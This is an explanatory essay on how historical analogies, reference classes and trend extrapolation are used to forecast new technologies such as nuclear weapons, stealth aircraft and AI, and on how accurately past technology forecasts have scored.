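# When Historical Analogies Mislead Forecasts of Unprecedented Technologies

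## What does it mean to forecast a new technology from history?

Forecasting a technology from history means predicting its future from what happened to earlier technologies, or to the same technology in earlier years. Governments, companies and scholars have done this for nuclear weapons and nuclear power, the internet, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI), often while calling the technology unprecedented. They have relied mainly on three methods, which people often confuse. The first is historical analogy, which means inferring something about a new case from one or a few past cases that share features with it. The second uses a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for a forecaster to count their outcomes, and a base rate, which is how often a given outcome occurred in that set. The third is trend extrapolation, which means extending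 a measured series, such as cost per unit, into the future.

Forecasters who argue by analogy assume that the features the two cases share produced the earlier outcome. Those who use a base rate assume that the new case is typical of its class, and those who extend a trend assume that whatever drove it will keep driving it. Any of these assumptions can be wrong for a particular technology. So "history is a good guide" and "this time is different" are both claims about how well a given comparison will predict a given outcome, and one way to test them is to check old forecasts whose results are now known.

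### Three answers to one question

Suppose a country fields a new weapon and wants to know how soon a rival will copy it.

An analyst forecasting how long a rival will take to copy a new weapon might use the atomic bomb as an analogy. The United States used the bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, which suggests about four years. That estimate depends on how closely the two situations resemble each other. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a US Air University thesis, notes that spies inside the American programme considerably shortened the Soviet work. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave Moscow at least two years' notice that a plutonium weapon was possible. If the new weapon's designers keep their secrets better, four years is too short, and the analogy doesn't show by how much.

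An analyst using a reference class would collect many comparable weapons and count those that rivals copied within five years. If rivals had copied 14 of 20, the base rate would be 70%, and that would be the forecast before anyone looked at the details of the new weapon. Real data are much sparser. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the leaders of some past technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. This range comes from selected examples, so it gives a rough idea of scale but not a probability.

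Brow studied how long a military lead lasts, which is closely related to how long a rival takes to copy a weapon. He looked at three cases. Britain's lead over Germany in early-warning radar was short, the American lead in atomic weapons ended in 1949, and the American lead in stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect, held for about twenty years. He concludes that "it depends." Only the bomb is a case of one country reproducing another's weapon. Germany had radar of its own, and Britain's edge came from connecting radar to its fighters and its command system. Brow dates the end of the general stealth lead to 2002 because Russia and China were by then building defences against stealth aircraft, whether or not they could build such aircraft themselves. With only one case of copying, a forecaster who relies on this study is reasoning by analogy.

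Trend extrapolation needs a series, such as the delay between the first and second owner of each successive weapon, which an analyst could plot and extend. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have grown exponentially more complex and therefore harder to imitate. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, while China, a century later, struggled to match American stealth fighters. An analyst who accepts this argument would forecast a longer delay than the older cases suggest. But two cases a century apart show only the direction of the trend and little about how steep it is. Extrapolators have better data on prices, where the best-known pattern is the experience curve, the fall in a product's unit cost as cumulative production grows. The risk in any extrapolation is a discontinuity, a sudden jump in technical performance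 far above the previous trend.

### Reference class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the theory behind the reference class method in the 1970s, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a routine for large construction projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
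2. Work out the distribution of the outcome in that class, for example how far costs overran and how often.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and read off its most likely outcome.

The standard illustration is one of Kahneman's own projects. In the 1970s (1976, according to *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, which reprints an account he wrote with Dan Lovallo), he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the team had met weekly for about a year when he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, to recall other teams that had started from nothing and to think of them at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished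 and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average, though his own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody used.

Kahneman and Tversky called the two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. The inside view is a forecast made from the details of the case, such as how many chapters remain and how long the last two took. The outside view is a forecast made from the record of similar cases, which here gave a 40% chance of never finishing and otherwise seven to ten years. Nothing in Fox's record supported an answer of 18 to 30 months. Kahneman blames the gap on events that no plan listed, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each was too unlikely to plan for, but some such event was very likely in a big project,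 and the other teams' completion times already included these delays.

The third step leaves room for judgment. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) starts by assuming that a project will do no better or worse than its predecessors, and allows adjustments afterwards. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) divides the method into five steps, one of which is an intuitive guess at where the project will fall in the distribution. Flyvbjerg describes the correction as pulling the forecaster's best guess toward the class average. In its simplest form, the corrected forecast is *A* + *r*(*G* − *A*), where *A* is the class average, *G* is the guess, and *r* is the correlation between earlier guesses and what happened. If *A* is 8.5 years, the midpoint of Fox's range, *G* is the team's typical guess of two years, and *r* is a weak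 correlation of 0.2, the corrected forecast is 7.2 years. If earlier guesses had no correlation with what happened, *r* is zero and the corrected forecast is the class average.

The close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years proves very little. Kahneman calls it "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. He claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies and can expose an inside-view forecast that is far from it.

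Choosing the class well is difficult because an event belongs to many classes with different base rates. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman gives the example of a new film, whose class could be the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. He says there is no single right answer and suggests looking at the statistics of several classes.

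Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. He expects the method to help most with projects that are new to the people planning them but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro line. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 papers by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, likewise describes the method's main use as project appraisal. The first nuclear reactor and advanced AI are well outside the setting for which Flyvbjerg developed it.

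### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of "about four years" can be judged right or wrong only after someone defines how close is close enough. Forecasts stated as probabilities can be tested more strictly. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a rival will copy the weapon within five years scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the rival does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

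A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which weapons are easy to copy. If rivals copy 30% of new weapons within five years, a forecaster who gives every new weapon a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21. Forecasters who can also tell which weapons are easier to copy get lower scores, which are better.

Both measures need many resolved questions. Superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, earned that name by answering short-range questions, which resolve quickly enough to build up a score. A forecast about a technology may take decades to resolve, and many such forecasts don't include a probability. Some are also self-altering, meaning that they change the outcome because people act on them. For example, a government that expects to lose its monopoly in four years may tighten security and keep it for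 eight.

### What "unprecedented" can mean

Sometimes "unprecedented" means that there is no earlier case. Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before July 1945, so a forecaster had no past explosions to count. The forecaster could either use a much wider class, such as devices that physicists considered possible on paper, or take the inside view and reason from the physics.

Forecasters often have some relevant past cases, but too few to estimate a rate precisely. Suppose rivals copied all three of three past weapons within five years. That wouldn't establish that rivals nearly always copy quickly, because even if the true rate were only 37%, all three would be copied that fast about one time in twenty. A handful of cases can rule out "never" and "always" but still leave most rates in between plausible.

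An analyst may also have many past cases that differ from the new one in the feature that matters. States have copied one another's weapons for centuries, so examples are plentiful, but if Gilli and Gilli are right about complexity, the older ones make copying look too easy. Which feature matters is also disputed. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli answer a critic, Professor Farley, who wondered whether Germany caught up quickly because the big-gun battleship was an easy type of innovation to imitate. They agree that types differ, but hold that the growth in complexity over 150 years outweighs those differences. Farley's suggestion implies that the analyst should look for past weapons of the same type, however old, whereas Gilli and Gilli's view implies discounting old weapons of any type.

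"This time is different" is usually a claim of this last sort, and it is easy to make. Cantarelli and colleagues list "uniqueness bias" among the causes that Flyvbjerg and others give for poor estimates. Planners with this bias dismiss the record of earlier projects because they believe their own is special, however closely it resembles them. The claim deserves more weight when the person making it names the feature that has changed and shows that differences in that feature affected outcomes in past cases, as Gilli and Gilli try to do.

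### Five things to forecast

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Develop, Borrow, Steal* reports that Robert Gates, then US Defense Secretary, predicted that Chinese stealth fighters would not appear until 2020. Images of one, the J-20, surfaced in 2010, so he was wrong by about a decade about when such an aircraft would first appear. His forecast would have looked much better if it had been about when China would have a fighter equal to the American ones, since Gilli and Gilli judged in 2019 that China had still not caught up. How we judge any forecast depends on which of five things it was about.

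| Target | The question for a stealth fighter | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Can anyone build an aircraft that radar barely detects? | One working aircraft |
| Date | When will a second country fly one? | A first flight |
| Performance and cost | How close will it come to the original, and at what price? | Test results and unit costs |
| Spread | How many air forces will operate such aircraft, and how soon? | Counts of aircraft in service |
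| Social effects | Will it change which wars states start or win? | Historical argument, often for decades |

Trend extrapolation works best for performance and cost, where people keep measurements. It is much less useful for judging whether a technology can work at all, because a technology that does not yet exist has no record of its own. Social effects are seldom measured over time, so forecasters tend to rely on analogy, and the evidence is hardest to interpret. It is especially hard to interpret for general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing, because their effects come through thousands of separate uses.

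Forecast dates for AI can differ by decades depending on which milestone is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the first existence of a capability from its deployment, and both from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, but that milestone also requires employers to put the machines to work.

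## Do analogies and reference classes improve forecasts?

Researchers have tested analogies and reference classes on business and labour disputes, construction budgets and short-range political questions. In these tests, forecasts usually improved slightly when people consulted past cases in an organised way. None of them involved forecasting a new technology, so applying the results to technology requires a further argument about why the methods worked.

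### Structured analogies

People often stop at the first analogy that supports what they already expect. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether a stricter procedure would help. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, lists the possible outcomes, and recruits experts likely to know of similar cases. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the target, and scores its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also picks the listed outcome closest to what happened in each analogy. The administrator, rather than the expert, then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, which is to choose the outcome matched to the analogy the expert scored highest.

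Green and Armstrong's working paper *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each of eight real conflicts. The researchers disguised the conflicts that experts might have recognised.

| Conflict | What the experts had to predict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco takeover | How a hostile bid for a telecoms company would end | 25 | 0 | 8 |
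| Artists' protest | How a sit-in at a gallery would end | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| 55% pay plan | Whether professional players would strike, and for how long | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Personal grievance | What mediation over a downgraded job would produce | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Zenith investment | How many new plants a manufacturer would commission | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Distribution channel | Whether a supermarket chain would accept a new way of selling appliances | 33 | 38 | 50 |
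| Water dispute | Whether a state would release water to its neighbour, and what the neighbour would do if not | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses dispute | How pay negotiations would end | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, barely better than chance, and structured analogies raised this to 46%. Most of the gain came from two conflicts, the players' pay plan and the water dispute. Without them, the average improvement drops from 14 percentage points to about 5. Zenith, in which a manufacturer was weighing an investment in expensive new technology, was the conflict closest to technology forecasting, and structured analogies improved accuracy there by two points.

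Experts who thought of more analogies made more accurate forecasts. Those who were asked for analogies but could think of none were right 34% of the time, compared with 38% for those with one and 56% for those with two or more. A single analogy therefore added little accuracy in this study, which is a problem for anyone who argues about a new technology from one famous precedent. Accuracy was highest, at 60%, when experts could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but that figure rests on only 23 forecasts. The other 72 forecasts were 39% accurate.

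Selection could explain some of this result. Green and Armstrong recruited volunteers by email and did not assign them to methods at random, and people who can recall several similar disputes may be better forecasters with or without the procedure. Participants who knew particular cases well were more accurate, but general expertise doesn't seem to explain the result, because experts with five or more years in conflict management were slightly less accurate than people with less experience.

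Experts also did worse when they overruled their own analogies. In 22 cases their forecasts contradicted the analogies they had just listed, and 25% of those forecasts were right. The fixed rule would have got 45%. Pooling everyone's analogies and choosing the most common outcome did no better than 40%, so counting analogies was less accurate than following the closest one. Adding analogies helps only if they are relevant, though with eight conflicts the difference in accuracy may be noise.

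The researchers' literature search found only one relevant earlier experiment, in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who had to think of similar past situations made less optimistic predictions and were twice as likely as the others to finish earlier than they had predicted.

### Reference classes in construction

The strongest evidence that a reference class can correct a forecast comes from construction costs, where most forecasts are too low. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) gives their average overruns, after inflation, as 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded that honest error could not explain such a consistent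 bias and that the best explanation was that people who wanted their projects approved had lied.

Planners can use this record of past overruns even if they don't know which forecasters lied. They look at the distribution of the overruns, decide how much risk of exceeding the budget they will accept, and add the matching percentage to the estimate. For example, if four in five past rail projects overran by less than 50%, adding 50% should leave a one-in-five risk of exceeding the budget. Flyvbjerg built reference classes of 172 roads, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels for this purpose. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners first used the method in 2004, for a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The method produced a budget of £400 million with a 20% risk of overrun.

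*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examines what happened after Britain made the method mandatory for major projects in 2003. A Treasury review of 50 earlier public projects had found an average overrun of 38%. Among 39 large transport projects approved after the change, the average was 5%.

Part of that fall is automatic, because a larger budget is harder to exceed. The spread of the errors better indicates whether planners could tell expensive projects from cheap ones, and it stayed wide. British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Park's comparison group of 68 American projects, whose planners did not use reference classes, had a standard deviation of 27 points. The method seems to have removed most of the average bias but left forecasts of individual projects poor.

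Park also compared how often projects stayed within budget. British planners were somewhat too cautious, aiming for 50% and achieving 62%, while American planners were too confident, aiming for 70% and achieving 53%. With 39 projects, the British miss could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for the American one.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The earlier British projects were not all transport projects, and Park left out cancelled projects and cost increases that came before the design was finished. A budget can also change the cost it forecasts. Park cites critics who point out that project managers may spend a generous contingency because it is there, and that planners who expect an upward correction may submit even lower estimates.

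### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

Randomised evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year the organisers posed 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which the team randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module lasting less than an hour. The module taught them to start from comparison classes (another name for reference classes), average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases.

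Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years, with new questions each year. The reported gain was 6 to 11%, which would improve a score of 0.20 to roughly 0.18 or 0.19. This improvement is small, but it takes little effort to achieve.

How much of the improvement came from comparison classes is less certain. In the first year, the project also tested a second module, which taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases but did not teach base rates. It improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the module that taught base rates. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in their explanations, and comparison classes were the principle most strongly associated with accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use them, so the better forecasters may have used them more. The experiment shows that training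 that includes base rates works, but the evidence that the base rates caused the improvement is only correlational.

### One road, three base rates

The reference class problem can arise even with an ordinary road. Suppose that in 2003 a British planner had to forecast the final cost of a privately financed road with an estimate of £100 million. The road belonged to at least three classes with a known record:

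- Large British public projects had overrun by 38% on average, which implies a final cost of £138 million.
- Roads in Flyvbjerg's international sample had overrun by 20%, which implies £120 million.
- Privately financed British projects had overrun by 1%, which implies £101 million.

All three figures describe the past correctly, and we can't choose between them by arithmetic alone. The cases in a narrow class are more like the new case, but there are fewer of them. The Treasury review, for example, included only 11 privately financed projects.

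One sensible response is to narrow the class only when there is reason to think the distinguishing feature affects the outcome. There was such a reason for private finance. According to the review, it shifts the risk of an overrun onto firms, which also have to prepare a more careful business case. Park adds that private investors have less to gain from flattering forecasts. Yet eight privately financed projects approved after 2003 overran by 9% on average, compared with 4% for conventionally financed ones, even though planners had used the new method for both. Eight projects are too few to refute the explanation, but a planner who had relied on the 1% figure would have been trusting a small sample supported by a plausible explanation.

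### When an analogy is good evidence

Choosing a single past case, like choosing a reference class, requires deciding which features matter. Counting similarities is not enough. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument as an example of very weak support. More astronomical similarities would not have made it much stronger, because Reid had no evidence that features of this kind give rise to life.

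The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966, two of which are useful for forecasting. First, the features the cases share must be causally connected, in the earlier case, to the outcome the forecaster wants to predict. Second, the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The atomic bomb example in the previous section would fail the second condition if spies were essential to the Soviet Union's four-year timetable and the new weapon's designers were known to have kept spies out.

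Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, later developed this approach into the articulation model. According to *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, the model concentrates on the link between the shared features and the predicted one, and distinguishes several types of link. The same work criticizes the model for leaving key terms, such as "essential" and "relevant", vague. That complaint is fair if one wants a formula, but Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal scheme for analogies exists, so a forecaster has to defend each analogy with facts about the two cases.

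In pharmacology, a sound analogy led to the discovery of a painkiller. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S shape, which only morphine had done before. Schaumann guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. A drug's structure influences its effects, and the curled tails suggested that meperidine was acting on the mice much as morphine did. Both similarities therefore had a plausible causal connection to the predicted effect, and Schaumann knew of no difference that ruled that effect out.

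The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on a much worse analogy when it approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Its officials looked only at Milford Haven, a British oil port that they considered the most comparable site. Green and Armstrong recount that Stewart and Leschine objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

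The officials had no good evidence that the features the two ports shared had kept Milford Haven safe, though the ports may well have been alike. Large spills are rare, so even a dangerous port is likely to go a short period without one. For example, a port that has one major spill every 30 years on average has about a 70% chance of getting through any given decade without one. Stewart and Leschine's objection was therefore already correct ten years before the accident. The accident doesn't by itself prove the analogy unsound, since a safe port can be unlucky.

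Hesse's causal condition rules out some analogies that led to correct predictions. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. From these he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, without knowing what caused the attraction. The encyclopedia entry cites this as evidence that the condition is too restrictive, since a strong correlation can support an analogy when the cause is unknown.

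Franklin, however, was proposing an experiment. An analogy needs much less support to justify a test than to justify a forecast that people will act on, and someone predicting a technology's social effects decades ahead usually can't run an experiment. For such forecasts, the stricter condition seems broadly right to me. The forecaster should at least be able to say why the old outcome happened.

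Green and Armstrong's experiment did not test this condition, because their experts scored overall similarity and never had to explain what caused each earlier outcome.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

The evidence for reference classes has given the term "outside view" a good reputation, and people now apply it to many other things. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) lists uses he had heard besides reference classes, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. His rough impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

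Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods is appropriate in some situations, but he objects to their shared name because it leads people to credit the weaker methods with support from the experiments on reference classes. Someone who says that rapid AI progress is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may only find the idea strange. He therefore recommends dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the specific method. He also rejects the argument that, because nobody has seen artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) arrive, people must rely on the outside view to forecast it. The outside view would be useful if there were a record of many past arrivals.

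Some readers thought the remedy went too far. One later reviewer of the post argued that people misuse many good concepts, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another defended the distinction between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder proposal "very sensible" but stood by his own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that a change of vocabulary would help, since people could start calling their favourite comparisons "reference class forecasting". Under his proposed test, a forecaster is making an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from one another. In his view, the successful experiments all concerned new cases of the same kind as the old ones, such as predicting how late someone will finish their Christmas shopping from how late they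 finished in earlier years. He distinguished this from picking five historical events that ended the same way and declaring that a sixth belongs with them. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added to his post that a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than an analogy does.

Other participants replied that the difference is a matter of degree. Even grouping this year's shopping with the last ten years' takes judgement, though an easy one. Tournament forecasters also have to choose their own reference classes. If that freedom made base rates useless, teaching people to use them should not have helped, but the Good Judgment Project's trained forecasters did improve.

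This reply refutes the strong claim that choosing a class by judgement makes the result worthless, but it gives much less support to using base rates for new technologies. Tournament questions usually concerned familiar kinds of event, such as missile tests and interventions in civil wars, and forecasters answered many of them, so a bad choice of class could show up in their scores. The commenter who made the argument also acknowledged that the freedom to choose might cause far more trouble elsewhere. Evidence over longer periods is scarcer, though it includes 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation and a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Yudkowsky's test is hard to apply precisely because it depends on which differences one counts, but it catches the worst cases. Radar, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft differ so much from one another that almost any new weapon could be put in the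 same class, and a class that loose gives little reason to expect the new weapon's outcome to resemble theirs.

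## How accurate have large collections of technology forecasts been?

Researchers have mostly measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts by scoring old ones, because a controlled experiment on forecasts that look decades ahead takes decades. The share they scored as correct ranges from 3% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from how each researcher chose the forecasts and defined a correct one. Only a few findings hold up across several studies.

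### Why famous hits and blunders prove nothing

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that most arguments about whether it works relied on a few old forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly. Such arguments provide almost no evidence, because the writer picked the examples after seeing how they turned out.

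In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Their successes included pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and cheap worldwide communication, perhaps through "light pipes". Their failures included people hibernating for months and miners digging with nuclear explosives. An article about only the successes or only the failures could be accurate in every detail without showing how often Kahn and Wiener were right.

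Judging accuracy by famous forecasts adds a further bias. In 2014 the press praised predictions that the novelist Isaac Asimov had made 50 years earlier, but Kott and Perconti wrote in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) that they knew of no count of how many had come true. Many people wrote about the future in the 1960s, and a few of them would look prescient by luck.

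### Four collections and their scores

To avoid this bias, a researcher has to choose a collection first and then score everything in it by one rule. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight judges to rate all 100 of Kahn and Wiener's innovations. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts made by different methods and over different periods. Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same scoring rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to forecasts at least ten years ahead, many of them about population or the economy. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020.

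| Study | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | Up to 33 | Judges' average rating meant "it has happened" | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, all on technology | Up to about 20 | Event came within 30% of the forecast period, either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | 10 or more | Same rule | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
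| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements | 20 to 30 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |

The scoring rules differ so much that these percentages shouldn't be used to rank the forecasters, and the gap between 76% and 14% may be due more to the rules than to forecasting skill. If someone predicted in 1990 that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, the 30% rule required it to appear between 2011 and 2029. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it in operations, even experimentally. If the weapon appeared in 1995, the prediction would pass their test but fail the 30% rule.

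Kott and Perconti also made the forecasts easier to score. They left out statements too vague to judge and removed caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Ten senior Army scientists then rated the statements in their own fields. When ratings differed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving more weight to the most knowledgeable raters. The final list included opposite predictions about electromagnetic guns on aircraft, so the 76% figure combines the records of more than one forecaster.

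Albright's judges used a five-point scale on which 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, and 3 something that had not happened yet. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a forecast counted as accurate only if its average was 2 or lower. This rule was stricter than it looks, because if seven judges gave a forecast 2 and the eighth gave it 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. Even so, the futurist Andy Hines got a similar result when he graded the same list alone. He judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and that another 25% had come close, for a total of 74% if near misses count.

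Scores for individual futurists depend even more on who does the grading. The blogger Dan Luu took well-known names from a Wikipedia list to avoid selecting them by their record. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%, and found the predictions of several others too vague to score. Kurzweil has claimed 86% for himself, and Luu arrived at 7% by checking the same list of predictions that an article cited in support of the 86%.

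For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%. Luu admits that picking them from memory may have biased the comparison, and it almost certainly did, because he remembered them for being right. Caplan also earned his score largely by betting against other people's rash predictions, so his record is little help in predicting which technologies will arrive. Luu concludes that deep knowledge of a field beats applying one big idea to everything. That may be true, but his scores can't establish it because he chose the two groups so differently.

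### Experts, numbers and distance

Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of each forecast, such as its method, subject and place of origin. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. Events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, so Fye and colleagues inferred that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger study by the same group, with 1,055 verified forecasts, in which forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons again did best.

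The later data from Mullins don't support relying on experts to predict whether an event will happen and on quantitative trends to predict when, because the trends did better at both. Excluding a few extreme outliers, 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true, whether on time or not, compared with 52 of 78 trend forecasts. When the event did happen, the expert forecasts missed the date by ten years on average, and the trend forecasts by about five.

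It would be rash to conclude from this that experts are poor forecasters. Nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample came from one report, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1964. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents with very different records:

- NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded 68% of the time.
- A United Nations report on urban and rural population succeeded 43% of the time.
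- A United Nations report on agriculture succeeded 20% of the time.

There are too few documents to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the subject and the authors. A population forecast, for example, may do well whatever method the forecaster uses, because most of the people it counts are already alive.

The evidence on whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead is also mixed. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop in success beyond ten years, even though their rule for counting a forecast as successful allows more years of error as the horizon grows. Mullins found no drop among long forecasts, with about a third succeeding at ten years, at 11 to 20 years and beyond 20. Her sample has no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it can't show whether accuracy falls during the first decade. The choice of documents could explain why the two studies disagree about longer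 forecasts, since Open Philanthropy picked Mullins's sources partly for their analytical rigour.

Mullins also reports that every method did better than guessing, but her test doesn't establish this. She estimated that a guesser would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that predicted dates were spread evenly over 36 years and actual events evenly over 59. She then tested whether any method had done significantly worse than 21%, found that none had, and concluded that all had done better. That doesn't follow, and expert forecasts in fact scored lower, at 17%. Forecasts from trends, models and scenarios clearly exceeded 21%, but the benchmark is questionable. The 59 years are the longest forecast plus the largest error in the trimmed sample, and a different choice would have changed the benchmark. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, wrote for Open Philanthropy that he found this kind of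 baseline unconvincing and that readers should not draw major conclusions from the results.

### Why computing forecasts did better

In Albright's study, judges found about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but less than about half in each of the other eight fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. In their study, forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not explain why. The gap is probably not a fluke, because it appears in three sets of forecasts scored under three different rules.

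Albright's explanation is that computing and communication technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and forecasters could see it. Falling costs also helped sustain the trend by making innovation cheaper and allowing more people to experiment and contribute. A forecaster who extended the trend could reasonably expect that machines only large organisations could then afford would spread widely. If this is right, forecasters should look for other technologies with long, steady trends.

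But other fields had trends too. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, pointed out that someone who projected the 1966 pace of change in materials, transport or drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one area where the projection would have been too low. Albright, writing in 2002, knew which trend had lasted. A forecaster in 1967 needed some reason to expect that computing would keep improving and aircraft would not. Statistical tests on many cost series are a better way to look for such reasons than lists of predictions.

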